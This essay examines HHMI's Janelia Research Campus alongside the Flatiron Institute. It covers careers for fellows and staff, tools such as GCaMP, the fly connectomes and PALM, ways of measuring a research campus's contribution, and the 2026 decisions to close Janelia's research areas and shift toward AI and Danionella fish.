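Janelia's closures in June 2026 could hurt long-term staff more than postdocs. A postdoc who joined a rodent lab in 2025 might have hoped to stay until 2030, but the lab has to close by about mid-2029, so the postdoc loses perhaps a year of a temporary job. A staff scientist who expected to spend 20 years at Janelia could lose much more, unless another group needs the same skills. The $1 million in transition funding that McMurray reported is for lab heads, who will presumably decide how much of it pays their staff.

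### A software engineer's path

Janelia's Scientific Computing Associates write software for its labs as an alternative to a postdoc. In March 2026, HHMI advertised for a *Scientific Computing Associate* with a master's degree or PhD to build virtual-reality worlds for fish and flies, so that biologists could study the animals' social behavior. The system had to respond within 8 milliseconds. The associate would also document the software so that other labs could use it. HHMI described publication only as a "potential opportunity".

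Janelia's *Scientific Computing Associates* page lists 12 former associates, eight of whom went straight into another job on campus. Roman Vaxenburg, for example, became a machine learning researcher in a Janelia lab and later joined Scientific Computing Software, the campus's central programming group. A ninth associate left for a PhD in Toronto and later came back. The other three went to a company, freelance work and an assistant professorship at Oberlin College.

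Janelia seems to use the post mainly to train and test its own future staff, though twelve people are too few for firm conclusions, and a page meant to attract applicants may leave some out. An engineer who stays can move between labs, project teams and the central group, and perhaps manage one. In mid-2026 Janelia was looking for a manager who would lead a team that analyses microscope images and still do some of the science.

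At Flatiron the same engineer could skip the trial period and apply for an open-ended job. Promotion might be harder, though, because the mathematics center requires its software research scientists to have a doctorate and three years' experience, or 10 to 15 years for the senior grade. Someone with only a master's degree could have a secure job as a software engineer but would probably need a PhD to reach the higher pay ranges.

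### A fellow's path

Fellows have shorter appointments. An astrophysicist who applies to Flatiron by the October 31, 2026 deadline would, if hired, move to New York in September 2027 for two years, with a third if her work goes well. She would choose her own research, have a budget for travel and visitors, and be able to use the institute's computers.

Flatiron hired her about ten months before her start date. If her next employer does the same, she will have to start applying in autumn 2028, barely a year after she arrives, unless she already knows she will get the third year. She therefore needs papers quickly, and spending her first year on a program that helps everyone else at the center would be risky.

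She can apply to stay as an associate research scientist for up to six years, and the institute may then review her for a post without a term limit. She could spend nine years at Flatiron before learning whether she can stay permanently. An assistant professor usually waits about six years for a tenure decision, but has often been a postdoc first.

Most fellows will have to leave because there isn't room to keep them all. Flatiron Institute's *Flatiron Research Fellow, Center for Computational Astrophysics* advertised eight positions in one round. If the center hired eight people every year, a building planned for about 250 researchers would not have room for all of them to stay.

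A fellow who leaves for a university may also have no grants to show. Carpenter wrote that Flatiron's scientists "cannot apply for grants", which makes the institute's rule seem closer to Janelia's than the foundation's public statements suggest. According to the Flatiron Institute, associates and research scientists affiliated with nearby universities may still work on grant applications there. A two-year fellow is less likely to have such an affiliation.

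Janelia appoints Theory Fellows for the full three years from the start, so they can wait longer before looking for their next job. One former fellow, Magdalena Schneider, is now a machine learning researcher in AI@HHMI, HHMI's AI initiative.

### Where former postdocs went

According to Janelia, about 40% of its former postdocs became professors or group leaders, compared with about 10% nationally. An undated campus flyer puts Janelia's share at 41%. Other former postdocs went into industry, government, finance, law and publishing. Flatiron's careers page has no similar count for its fellows.

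Janelia does not explain how it calculated either number. The national figure could cover fields with very different job markets, or people who finished more recently. Janelia can also choose strong applicants, many of whom would have done well anywhere. So the fourfold difference does not measure how much the campus helped its postdocs, though it suggests that three or four years without grant applications has not ruined their prospects.

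The campus also prepares them to leave. It runs a workshop on writing grant proposals and a six-week programme in which postdocs practise presenting a research plan at a blackboard, as they would in a university interview. Janelia bans most outside grants, but they can apply for an award from the Burroughs Wellcome Fund, a medical charity, that also supports the first three years of a faculty job.

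### Credit for work done in teams

Both campuses want their scientists to work together, but most postdocs will have to impress an employer who looks first at the order of names on their papers. Suppose four postdocs spend three years building one instrument and publish a single paper about it. Even if two of them share first place, the other two leave without a first-author paper from those years, though each might have had one by working alone.

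Janelia credits joint work in its own reviews, which helps people while they are there, but Rubin and O'Shea expected nearly all its scientists to move elsewhere eventually.

Under HHMI's *Immediate Access to Research* policy, which took effect for new papers in January 2026, reviews of Janelia's group leaders use the latest preprint, a version that scientists post online themselves, instead of the journal article. This helps people whose best work is still waiting for a journal's decision, but it does little about author order. In deciding which papers HHMI's scientists must post, the policy treats a lab's contribution as major only if someone from the lab is a sole or joint first, last or corresponding author, so an engineer listed fifth on six important papers would not meet that definition on any of them.

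Carpenter's group at Flatiron divided the work differently. Most of its permanent scientists and engineers worked on open-source software, but he let postdocs concentrate on research because they "need to get a job". This is an honest and probably kind response to the job market, but it leaves most of the maintenance to permanent staff and gives postdocs who enjoy building software less practice at it.

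The astrophysics center has since created a fellowship for that kind of postdoc. New software is a central part of the job, and fellows get career advice for work inside and outside universities, according to Flatiron Institute's *Flatiron Software Research Fellow, CCA*. The salary was $91,000 in the 2025 round, according to Flatiron Institute's *Flatiron Research Software Fellow, Center for Computational Astrophysics* (2025). Fellows have two or three years to produce software they can show employers, but they still have to find one who values it.

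A lasting job deals with the problem more directly, because staff who do not have to leave can worry less about how strangers will judge their publication lists. Rubin and O'Shea thought this was why career staff suited long, risky, collaborative projects better than students and postdocs did. But job security may not be enough by itself. In a 2024 survey and workshop, staff of Swedish research facilities called the country a stable and attractive place to work and said their skills kept improving. *From Recruitment to Retirement*, the report on the results, still identified a lack of recognition for that expertise as a barrier to a sustainable career.

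## What has Janelia produced that lasts, and how can a campus's contribution be measured?

Janelia's sensor team works on GCaMP, a protein that glows when a nerve cell is active and probably the campus's most widely used product. Janelia has also made wiring diagrams of the fly's nervous system, new microscopes and brighter dyes, and its biologists have discovered a good deal about how flies know which way they are facing. Many labs use the tools, but it is hard to say how long they would have waited for something similar if HHMI had never built the campus.

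### GCaMP

A fine electrode can record a nerve cell's electrical impulses very precisely but reaches only a limited number of cells. With the protein GCaMP, a neuroscientist can watch large groups of cells through a microscope. The animal's nerve cells make the protein themselves from a gene the scientist gives them, so the scientist can return to the same cells for weeks.

When a nerve cell fires, calcium flows into it. Calmodulin, at one end of GCaMP, binds the calcium and then attaches to a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, at GCaMP's other end. This alters the green fluorescent protein between them, which then glows more brightly. When the calcium level falls, calmodulin releases the peptide and the glow fades (Broussard, Liang and Tian, 2014, *Monitoring activity in neural circuits with genetically encoded indicators*).

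Junichi Nakai and colleagues in Japan published the first GCaMP in 2001. Janelia's scientists started improving it in 2006, according to Janelia (2023). The table lists their main versions. The first four descriptions come from *Lighting Up Ca2+ Dynamics in Animal Models*, a review of calcium sensors.

| Version | Published | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| GCaMP3 | 2009 | Bright enough to find the cells that contain it, but unable to show single impulses in a living animal |
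| GCaMP5 | 2012 | About three times GCaMP3's range between dim and bright |
| GCaMP6 | 2013 | Showed single impulses, and worked over many weeks |
| jGCaMP7 | 2019 | Showed single impulses across wide areas of brain |
| jGCaMP8 | 2023, after an early release in 2020 | Brightened nearly ten times faster than earlier versions |

Speed had been the main remaining problem. A signal passes between nerve cells in about 2 milliseconds, but the older sensors began to glow after about 50 milliseconds and kept glowing for about 600, so if a cell fired several times in quick succession, the scientist saw one long glow. Earlier attempts to make GCaMP faster had also made it less sensitive.

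Loren Looger, then a group leader, and Yan Zhang, a senior scientist, started with the peptide, because how it binds calmodulin helps to set the sensor's speed. They tried about 30 replacements and chose one from an enzyme found in the lining of blood vessels. They also varied the short links that join the protein's parts, and put the 35 most promising sensors into cultured nerve cells. They picked a good one, worked out its structure, changed the amino acids where its parts touch, and combined the changes that helped. Zhang, Rózsa and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fast and sensitive GCaMP calcium indicators for imaging neural populations* that they had screened 813 variants in nerve cells in total. About 80% responded detectably to a single impulse, but only 19% responded more strongly than the older jGCaMP7f.

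The sensor team had developed the test years earlier. Wardill, Chen and colleagues (2013) described it in *A Neuron-Based Screening Platform for Optimizing Genetically-Encoded Calcium Indicators*. They grew rat nerve cells in dishes, used an electric field to make the cells fire a known number of times, and filmed the sensors' glow. Earlier developers had mostly tested sensors in other kinds of cells, whose signals change much more slowly.

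One of the scores was the relative change in brightness, (*F* − *F*₀)/*F*₀, where *F*₀ is the brightness at rest and *F* the brightness after an impulse. A cell that goes from 100 units to 159 scores 0.59. The fast version of jGCaMP8 later scored 0.59 in cells from the cerebellum, compared with 0.34 for jGCaMP7f and 0.29 for GCaMP6f, according to *Precise calcium-to-spike inference using biophysical generative models*. It also brightened in about 3 milliseconds, while the other two took 14 and 18.

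The project took four years. It produced three sensors because no single variant was best at everything. One fades quickly, one is especially sensitive but fades slowly, and one is a compromise between the two. Looger told Janelia that a single lab could not have done it, or would have needed five times the time and money. He was praising his own project and gave no calculation, but a lab of three people would have struggled to test 813 variants.

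### The fly wiring diagrams

A connectome is a map of the nerve cells in a piece of nervous tissue and the connections between them. To make one, scientists photograph the tissue in extremely thin layers with an electron microscope, and software traces each cell from layer to layer. The software makes many mistakes, such as treating two cells as one or losing a thin branch, so people have to correct its work and then label the cells by type.

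Janelia's fly team has worked on this for well over a decade. Its first large result, published in 2020, covered roughly 25,000 nerve cells in about half of a female fly's central brain. Harald Hess's lab at Janelia had adapted a microscope that shaves a few nanometres off the tissue with a beam of ions, photographs the new surface and repeats the process for months. Google researchers supplied the tracing software, and Janelia staff did most of the correcting.

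A different group, the Princeton-led consortium FlyWire, published the first map of a whole adult fly brain in 2024. It shows the connections of about 139,000 cells in a female's brain. Princeton's researchers did the automated tracing and recruited scientists and volunteers around the world to correct it, and a group in Cambridge, England, led much of the labelling. But they worked from images that Davi Bock's lab had made at Janelia and released in 2018.

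In 2025 Janelia finished a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which *Male CNS Connectome* describes as the first of its kind. It covers the central brain, the optic lobes that process vision, and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Mapping the brain and cord of the same animal matters because many of the cells that control walking and flight run between the two. With separate maps of two flies, scientists had to guess which cell in the brain belonged to which fibre in the cord.

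| Map | Images | Automated tracing | Correction and labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a female brain, 2020 | Janelia | Google | Mostly Janelia |
| Whole female brain, 2024 | Janelia | Princeton | Princeton, Cambridge and many other labs |
| Whole male nervous system, 2025 | Janelia | Google | Janelia and Cambridge |

Janelia made the images for all three maps, but it made each map with partners who brought their own money and staff. An account of what HHMI's spending achieved should not count those contributions as Janelia's.

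The maps will probably stay useful longer than any one version of GCaMP. Few labs would choose GCaMP3 for a new experiment today, whereas a correct list of a fly's connections will still be correct in 30 years. The list describes only one animal, though, and wiring differs somewhat between flies.

### Microscopes and dyes

Strong light damages living cells. Eric Betzig, a physicist who became one of Janelia's first group leaders, pointed out that life evolved under about a tenth of a watt of sunlight per square centimetre, while the microscopes that show the finest detail need between a thousand and a billion watts over the same area. Many of these microscopes are also too slow to follow what happens in a cell.

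In response, Betzig's group developed lattice light-sheet microscopy. A light-sheet microscope illuminates the specimen from the side with a thin sheet of light, so only the layer in focus is lit. An ordinary sheet stays thin for only a short distance before it spreads. Betzig's group made the sheet from a regular pattern of overlapping beams, called an optical lattice, which stays thin over a longer distance. They could then film a dividing cell in three dimensions, or record a fast-swimming single-celled organism about three times a second. The group published the method in 2014, and the German company Zeiss now sells a version.

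Janelia also lets outsiders use new instruments before they are on sale. Janelia says its Advanced Imaging Center offers visiting scientists free access to four microscopes. This access is probably more useful than a microscope's plans to a small university that has nobody to build one.

The dyes came from the chemist Luke Lavis's lab. Biologists attach fluorescent dyes to proteins to see where the proteins are in a cell, and a brighter dye lets them use less light. A common dye wastes much of the light it absorbs by twisting instead of glowing. Lavis's group replaced the dye's two nitrogen-containing side groups with small, stiff rings, and the new dye glowed about twice as efficiently. The change was simple enough to work on many related dyes, so the group soon had a range of colours.

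### How a fly keeps track of direction

Janelia's founders wanted discoveries about the brain as well as instruments for studying it. One of the best discoveries came from Vivek Jayaraman's lab. In 2015 he and Johannes Seelig held a fly under a microscope while it walked on a floating ball inside a virtual-reality display. They used GCaMP to watch a ring of cells near the middle of its brain. At any moment, cells in one part of the ring were active, and when the fly turned, the active patch moved around the ring like a compass needle. The patch followed landmarks on the display, and in complete darkness it still tracked the fly's turns, though it gradually drifted.

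Theorists had suggested in the 1990s that rats might track direction with a ring of this kind. In their models, each cell excites its neighbours and suppresses cells farther away, so only one patch of cells can stay active. Jayaraman's lab and its collaborators tested this in 2017 by using light to switch on cells in another part of the fly's ring. The original patch disappeared and the new one remained, as the theory predicts.

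The ring also needs a way to move the patch. A second set of cells receives the patch's position and sends it back to the ring shifted one step left or right. When the fly turns, the cells for one side become more active than those for the other and push the patch around the ring. Jayaraman's lab and Gaby Maimon's lab at Rockefeller University in New York both published evidence for this in 2017. Scientists later used the 2020 wiring diagram to check which cells in the ring connect to which.

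This work benefited from having a sensor, virtual-reality equipment, theorists and a wiring diagram in one place at Janelia. But Maimon's lab, at a university, found the same mechanism at about the same time. By then anyone could get the sensor, GCaMP, and by sharing its tools Janelia had made it easier for other labs to match its own biologists.

### Where did Betzig do his prize-winning work?

Betzig shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Stefan Hell and William Moerner for microscopes that show details too small for ordinary light microscopes. A Janelia flyer lists him under "Janelia by the Numbers" as the campus's one Nobel Prize winner. He worked at Janelia when he won, but he and Hess had developed the method before the campus opened.

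Even a perfect lens turns a single glowing molecule into a blurred spot about 200 nanometres wide. If two molecules are closer together than that, their spots merge. Betzig's method, photoactivated localization microscopy (PALM), uses molecules that stay dark until violet light switches them on. The light is so weak that only a few molecules come on at a time, and they are usually far apart. A computer finds the centre of each spot, and the process starts again with other molecules. After about 20,000 pictures, the computer plots all the centres together.

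The centre of a blurred spot can be located to within much less than the spot's width. If the blur has a standard deviation *s* and the camera detects *N* photons, the error in the centre is about *s*/√*N*, ignoring background light. With a blur of 100 nanometres and 100 photons, the error is about 10 nanometres. Making a detailed picture is harder because it requires locating many molecules. Betzig calculated that seeing 20-nanometre details in a flat image means picking out one glowing molecule among 500 in the same spot, so the other 499 have to be almost completely dark.

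He had the basic idea long before he could solve that problem. At Bell Labs he had studied single molecules, and he and his colleague Hess had used colour to distinguish light sources that were too close together to separate by position. He left in 1994, partly because he thought the company no longer valued basic science. He published the idea in 1995 while out of research, then spent seven years developing and selling a machine tool for his father's company and, by his own account, sold two.

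In 2005 Betzig and Hess visited a microscopist in Florida and learned about proteins that light can switch on. George Patterson and Jennifer Lippincott-Schwartz had made an important one at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). As Betzig (2014) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Single Molecules, Cells, and Super-Resolution Optics*, he and Hess were unemployed and thought a grant would take too long. They each put in $25,000 and built their microscope in Hess's living room in California, partly from old Bell Labs equipment.

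They then took it to Lippincott-Schwartz's lab at NIH, where Patterson prepared the cells. According to NIH's *Eric Betzig's Nobel Prize*, Lippincott-Schwartz's institute helped pay for parts. By October 2005 Betzig and Hess were affiliated with HHMI, which also contributed money. The paper came out in 2006, shortly before Janelia opened.

The prize-winning work happened in a living room and a government lab, with some late support from HHMI. Bell Labs also has a reasonable claim to credit, since both men learned much of what they needed there. NIH called the prize a "homegrown success", which fits the experiments better than the idea. In its 2014 announcement, HHMI accurately described PALM's developers as scientists at Janelia, but a reader could easily conclude that they had developed the method there. Janelia's *PALM Suitcase*, a page of campus history, is clearer, explaining that Hess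 brought the microscope in pieces in his hand luggage on his first visit.

Janelia does deserve credit for hiring them. Rubin offered the two physicists jobs before their new paper was out, when they had not published for ten years, and few universities would have done that. Betzig and Hess also did important work there. Hess built a version of PALM that measures depth very precisely, and Betzig returned to the optical lattices he had dropped for PALM in 2005. Lippincott-Schwartz now also has a lab at Janelia.

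The case shows that prizes are a poor measure of a campus's contribution. The award came eight years after the paper and 19 years after the idea, and by then Betzig had changed employers. A Nobel Prize also goes to at most three people. Betzig thought a fourth method, structured illumination, deserved a share. One of its pioneers, Mats Gustafsson, had joined Janelia but died in 2011, and a count of Nobel Prizes leaves him out.

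### Citations and shipments

Rubin and O'Shea published the most detailed figures on the use of Janelia's tools in 2019:

| Product | Use by 2019 |
|---|---|
| GCaMP sensors | More than 3,600 citations of three papers, and more than 4,800 copies of the DNA sent out |
| Janelia's fluorescent dyes | More than 5,600 samples sent to more than 900 labs |
| Fly lines for switching on a gene in chosen cells | Sent to 1,500 labs |
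| Microscopes | Four on sale or on the way; more than 270 licences for research or open hardware |

These are large numbers for one campus, and they show that Janelia's tools reach people who have no connection with it. But they count shipments rather than experiments. The supplier records one order whether a lab never uses its sample or copies the DNA and shares it with everyone in the building.

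Citation counts can understate how much a tool is used, because scientists cite a new method carefully, then stop once it becomes ordinary. They also switch to the newest version, so GCaMP6's paper loses citations when jGCaMP8 succeeds. The count also depends on how many people work in the field, so an excellent tool for studying fly larvae will get fewer citations than a decent one for studying mice.

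Newer figures are less complete. The undated flyer reports only that Janelia has sent out "thousands" of dyes, sensors and fly lines. Addgene's *pGP-AAV-syn-jGCaMP8s-WPRE Citations (31)*, a page from the nonprofit that distributes the DNA, listed 31 articles in early 2026 for one form of jGCaMP8. Because that count covers a single item, it isn't comparable with the 3,600 and doesn't show that interest has fallen. One of the 31 articles appeared in October 2021, well over a year before the journal paper on jGCaMP8, so Janelia's early release gave at least one lab a head start.

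Neither kind of count shows what would have happened otherwise. If Janelia had sent out nothing, some of those labs would have used another sensor, and a few would have made their own.

### The deletion test

Rubin's deletion test, which is whether others would have done the work just as soon, addresses that directly. In 2019 Rubin and O'Shea were confident that Janelia passes, but they did not apply the test to each of its products.

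For GCaMP the answer is mixed. Nakai's group, by then at Saitama University, kept improving its own sensors. *Genetically Encoded Green Fluorescent Ca2+ Indicators with Improved Detectability* (Ohkura, Sasaki and colleagues, 2012) reported two that detected every single impulse in brain slices, some months before Janelia published GCaMP6, though a slice is an easier test than a living animal. Other researchers had also swapped the peptide for a faster one before jGCaMP8 came out. When Zhang and colleagues tried the best known of those sensors, XCaMP, it was about ten times dimmer than their own in mice and too dim to use in flies. They were testing a competitor's sensor, but they also found a chemical reason for its dimness in the purified protein.

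Without Janelia, neuroscientists would still have had sensors of this type, but they would probably have waited longer for good ones. The size of Janelia's contribution depends heavily on how much longer. If 1,000 labs use a new sensor and would otherwise have got an equally good one two years later, Janelia has given them 2,000 lab-years of better measurements. For a six-month delay, the figure would be 500. Nobody seems to have estimated the delay for any of Janelia's products, and a simple pass or fail doesn't show it.

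The wiring diagrams are stronger evidence that Janelia made a difference. Even the Princeton and Cambridge map started from Janelia's images, and few university labs could have kept a microscope running and a team of correctors employed for years. Other groups had the skills, including one at Harvard that imaged a fly's nerve cord, so the maps would probably have been made eventually without Janelia, plausibly several years later. The direction-finding work is weaker evidence, because Seelig and Jayaraman saw the moving patch first but Maimon's lab was close behind.

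PALM would fail the test even if Betzig and Harald Hess had invented it at Janelia. Samuel Hess at the University of Maine and Xiaowei Zhuang at Harvard each developed a very similar method in 2006. Betzig and Harald Hess worked day and night because they knew others could have the same idea. Zhuang was an HHMI Investigator, so HHMI was already paying for equivalent work through the Investigator programme, which it had decided not to expand.

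The test also leaves open what the scientists would have done if HHMI had never built Janelia. Looger, Jayaraman and Lavis would presumably have worked somewhere else and made some of their discoveries there. Similarly, when geneticists remove a gene, another sometimes takes over its job, and the animal looks normal even though the missing gene had been useful. A fair deletion test has to allow for the scientists finding other jobs and HHMI spending the money another way.

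### Comparison with similar scientists

Another approach is to compare the results of similar scientists who worked under different conditions. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared HHMI Investigators with scientists funded by NIH, whose grants are shorter and tied to particular projects.

Because HHMI picks people who are already doing very well, Azoulay and colleagues needed a comparison group of scientists who had also impressed a jury. They started with 73 Investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. They then estimated each person's probability of becoming an Investigator from what HHMI could have seen at the time, including important papers, NIH money, career age and type of lab. They dropped 49 people who had no reasonable counterpart in the other group.

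One version of the analysis weighted each remaining prize winner by *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the person's chance of becoming an Investigator. Someone with a 50% chance counts as one person, someone with a 10% chance as about a ninth of a person, and someone with an 80% chance as four. This makes the comparison group resemble the Investigators much more closely. The preferred version also compared each person's later output with their own earlier output, which removes any fixed difference in talent.

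On this estimate, investigators published 39% more papers than they would have otherwise, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before. These extra failures fit better with scientists taking more risks than with a jury simply picking brilliant people, which should not have led to more failures. The difference in output took four or five years to appear, so a review after three years would have missed it.

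The method still works only if the researchers measured everything that mattered to HHMI's jury. Nintil, a blog about science and progress, doubted that they had. Before their appointment, the Investigators already had more than twice as many top papers as the prize winners, and the best Investigators were far ahead of any prize winner. The blog also pointed out that the results describe people appointed in the 1990s, when NIH grants were often shorter. Azoulay and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out that the jury had spotted people who were about to branch out anyway, and they noted that Investigators did not publish more papers per dollar.

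No one appears to have published a matched comparison of this kind for Janelia or Flatiron. It would be harder than the original. Janelia had only 48 labs in mid-2026, so one exceptional scientist could change the campus average. About a fifth of its group leaders in 2019 had come straight from graduate school and had almost no earlier output to compare with. Papers are also a poor measure of a project team's work. Ten engineers who spend four years on a sensor may publish one article, while a university group of the same size may publish 20 without changing how anyone does experiments. Papers are a similarly poor measure of Flatiron's software, and many of its senior scientists also hold university posts, so researchers would have to divide the credit between the institutions.

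The best comparison group for Janelia's scientists is probably the people who nearly went there, either because they turned down an offer or because they came just below the cut. Azoulay and colleagues had no such list for HHMI's Investigators and had to use prize winners instead. HHMI presumably knows who Janelia's finalists were and could share its records with an outside economist. The economist could follow the finalists for ten years or more and count tools and datasets as well as papers, along with the money each person spent.

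### Sixty more Investigators

Instead of building Janelia, HHMI could have appointed 60 Investigators. At its 2006 spending per Investigator, they would have cost roughly $90 million a year. That is close to the campus's opening budget of $80 million, and HHMI would not have had to pay for any buildings.

Azoulay and colleagues' results give a rough idea of what HHMI gave up. Investigators published 29 articles on average in their first five years, so 60 of them would have published about 1,740. Most of those articles would have appeared anyway, because the scientists already had labs. If HHMI's support raises output by 39%, about 490 would be extra. Even that estimate may be too high, since the benefit was slow to appear and the next 60 candidates might have gained less than the first 300. The economists were unsure how far HHMI could expand the programme with the same results.

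Their study supports long, flexible funding, which Janelia also offers. It is sometimes treated as evidence for HHMI's approach in general, but everyone in it worked at a university, so it cannot show that a campus adds anything. If anything, it makes Janelia harder to justify, because the alternative to funding Janelia was a programme with good evidence behind it.

The best argument for Janelia is that it did different work from HHMI's Investigators. Rubin and O'Shea wrote that many of its major achievements, such as carefully tested tools and large joint projects, were in areas that Investigators did not generally pursue. The wiring diagrams and jGCaMP8 support this claim. Sixty separate labs might have produced several more discoveries like the fly's compass, but they probably would not have produced a complete map of the fly's nervous system. Whether HHMI chose well depends on how much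 a widely used tool is worth compared with several hundred good papers, which citation counts can't measure.

Rubin and O'Shea also wrote the main favourable assessment of Janelia, while Rubin was running the campus and O'Shea was running HHMI. It appeared in *eLife*, a journal that HHMI had helped to found, a connection disclosed in the article. They were candid about several problems, including Janelia's steady drift toward ordinary academic habits. But people who have spent 12 years and a great deal of money on a project are not well placed to judge whether they should have done something else. They expected the importance of Janelia's tools to take another decade to become clear, until around 2029.

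## Why did Janelia adopt fixed-term research areas and then close them early?

By 2019 Janelia's leaders were worried about what Rubin and O'Shea described as "a slow, steady drift toward a more conventional environment" whenever managers did not push against it. Scientists put more effort into keeping successful programmes going and documenting their own achievements, and less into risky work with people from other disciplines. HHMI responded by giving each research area 15 years, after which a new one would replace it. In June 2026 it decided to close both areas it had started on those terms, one of them less than four years old.

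### Lessons from the first twelve years

HHMI had learned that it could recruit excellent scientists without offering tenure, and many recruits had given up tenure to come. It had also learned that some people could run a lab without first being a postdoc, but they rarely put themselves forward, so Janelia had to seek them out. Janelia also did well with people from industry and with what Rubin and O'Shea called "brilliant misfits", who would probably have struggled as professors.

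Scientists rarely changed their working style after they arrived at Janelia, so Rubin and O'Shea concluded that it had to describe its culture explicitly and hire only people who actively wanted to work that way.

Rubin and O'Shea blame the drift more on incentives than on personality. Scientists need papers that will impress their next employer, and those who have spent years making a field productive want to stay in it and enjoy the rewards instead of starting again on something new. Janelia's careful hiring of people who liked collaborating should have prevented the drift if personality was the cause, but it could not change what other employers valued.

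### Why 15 years?

HHMI's remedy was to change Janelia's research areas at regular intervals. Rubin and O'Shea argued that Janelia should leave a field once its tools and ideas had worked, because the field would then attract other funders and universities could take over. They thought Janelia should also acknowledge failure and leave if it could not make a breakthrough in a reasonable time.

They wrote that nobody can tell in advance how long a field will need Janelia, or even recognise at the time that Janelia's contribution has begun to shrink. They therefore wanted to set the date for leaving a field beforehand, and chose 15 years based on what the campus had done in its first 12. Janelia's *About Us* dates the new model to 2017 and gives the term as "roughly" 15 years.

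Rubin and O'Shea also expected a deadline to create urgency and to make scientists in a new area depend on one another, as Janelia's first scientists had when the campus opened. It would let HHMI drop a subject without judging the people who studied it, because the best of them could carry on elsewhere as HHMI Investigators.

Under the full plan, Janelia would have three research areas at a time, with one ending and another beginning every five years. The number of group leaders would grow from roughly 45 to 60. Tool-building and computation would stay outside the cycle, since any new area would need them. HHMI would choose future areas by open competition, partly because Rubin and O'Shea did not claim to be especially good at identifying promising ones. They acknowledged that this much turnover would be hard to manage gracefully, and that HHMI might replace productive research with something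 worse.

### How HHMI set up the two areas

HHMI created the first new area, Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience, in 2019 without a competition. It combined and refocused its existing neurobiology programmes, picked the founding scientists from its current group leaders, and recruited more. This was a cautious start to a radical policy, because the new area extended one of Janelia's original fields. Rubin and O'Shea had just argued that defending Janelia's lead in those fields would not justify HHMI's continued investment.

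HHMI opened a competition for the second area. In *Research Head/Senior Group Leader, Janelia Research Campus*, the notice that gave the $250 million budget, HHMI asked for two-page proposals by June 2019. An advisory board drawn from universities, private institutions and industry would help choose semi-finalists. The semi-finalists could hold workshops at Janelia before writing 12-page proposals, which they would present at a symposium on March 17–19, 2020. HHMI's leaders would make the final choice that spring or summer. HHMI wrote without qualification that the winning area "will be supported for 15 years".

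The symposium was scheduled for the week when much of the United States was shutting down because of Covid-19. That October, Janelia (2020) announced 4D Cellular Physiology as its next 15-year area but mentioned neither the competition nor a winner. Janelia scientists Ron Vale (then executive director), Nelson Spruston and Jennifer Lippincott-Schwartz would lead a year of online workshops to work out the area's research questions. HHMI may have abandoned the competition, or used ideas from it without hiring an outside leader, but either way insiders shaped the area.

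Cell biologists usually study cells in a dish. Researchers in the new area would study them in living tissue, where they interact with many other kinds of cell. In an interview with ASCB, the American Society for Cell Biology, Lippincott-Schwartz said that Janelia had the right tools, including electron microscopes that image whole tissues slice by slice and software that reconstructs the cells. Vale called the subject a great challenge "for a whole research community" and said the field was ready to move toward it. This was a good reason to pursue the science, but it was also a concern for Janelia, because other labs would soon be doing the same work if the whole field moved in that direction.

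In June 2022 Janelia named Lippincott-Schwartz the area's permanent head and announced two other senior group leaders and six group leaders (Janelia, 2022). Four of the six were postdocs and one was a graduate fellow, so most were starting their first labs. Janelia planned to officially begin research in September and to recruit seven more group leaders. It was still introducing new ones in July 2024, when it profiled Alejandro Aguilera Castrejon, a developmental biologist who had just joined.

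### AI@HHMI

HHMI had expected to choose a third research area in 2024 or 2025. In August 2024 it instead announced AI@HHMI, a programme that will spend $500 million over ten years on AI projects in the life sciences. That is $50 million a year, about three times the annual budget for a research area in the 2019 competition notice.

The programme is based at Janelia but also serves the more than 300 labs that HHMI supports elsewhere. HHMI said that its Investigators, Freeman Hrabowski Scholars and Janelia group leaders could propose projects, and that it would fully fund those it accepted. A new team of AI scientists, engineers and roboticists would carry out the projects at Janelia with the labs that proposed them. Under this approach, which HHMI called "AI-in-the-Loop", AI systems would help design experiments, run automated equipment and look for general principles in the data. By the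 end of the 2025 fiscal year, HHMI had announced six projects.

Janelia did not get both the third area and AI, although HHMI may never have decided to replace one with the other. Janelia also did not grow as planned. HHMI's filings, as reproduced by Impala, list 43 group leaders and senior group leaders in both the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years.

| | Plan in 2019 | Situation in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
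| Research areas at one time | Three | Two, both closing |
| Choice of new areas | Open competition | Insiders shaped the only area added after 2019 |
| Length of an area before HHMI decides to end it | 15 years | About seven years for cognitive neuroscience, less than four for cellular physiology |
| Group leaders | About 60 | 43 in fiscal year 2025 |

### June 2026

Janelia announced its new direction in mid-June. NPR's coverage was about the fish, *Danionella*, and the AI system that would help scientists study it. A week later, McMurray revealed that HHMI was also closing both research areas and phasing out work on rodents.

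The six to eight rodent labs that have to leave will each get $1 million on top of their three years' notice. Spruston, by then executive director, said Janelia had offered other labs the chance to redirect their work toward the new projects. The changes do not affect HHMI's Investigators or its other outside scientists.

Labs that study flies and larval zebrafish can continue for now, because Janelia wants to test its new technology on those animals first. Spruston said it was too early to know whether Janelia, which is famous for its fly research, would phase out these labs too once the *Danionella* work was running.

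HHMI does not appear to have published a fuller account of the closures since June, or to have said where the rodent labs will go.

### Why a transparent fish?

Rubin wants to record every nerve cell in a brain at once while the animal behaves. A fly's brain sits inside an opaque shell, and zebrafish are transparent only as larvae. An adult *Danionella* has transparent skin and a skull with no top, so researchers can see its brain directly through a microscope. The species that neuroscientists prefer, *Danionella cerebrum*, got its own name only in 2021.

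According to NPR, scientists at Janelia can already monitor large numbers of nerve cells in larval zebrafish, which have about 80,000. An adult *Danionella* has about 650,000. Scientists often hold the fish still to image its brain. Janelia wants to monitor all of its nerve cells, and eventually to follow individual cells while the fish swims freely. Janelia also plans to map every connection in the fish's brain, as it did for the fly.

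Hamilton (2026) reported in *Why a brain research lab is switching from fruit flies to tiny fish* that the tiny fish *Danionella* swims in schools and courts mates, and that males defend territory with loud clicks. O'Shea said she would be "ecstatic" if, in ten years, scientists really understood one complex behaviour, such as schooling. Rubin accepts that the project may fail.

About ten of Janelia's scientists already worked on the fish, and one lab, according to Janelia, studies the mental abilities of adult fish. Janelia is now tripling its fish space to 6,000 square feet. If the project reaches 100 scientists, that will equal more than a quarter of the roughly 350 who worked on the campus in 2019.

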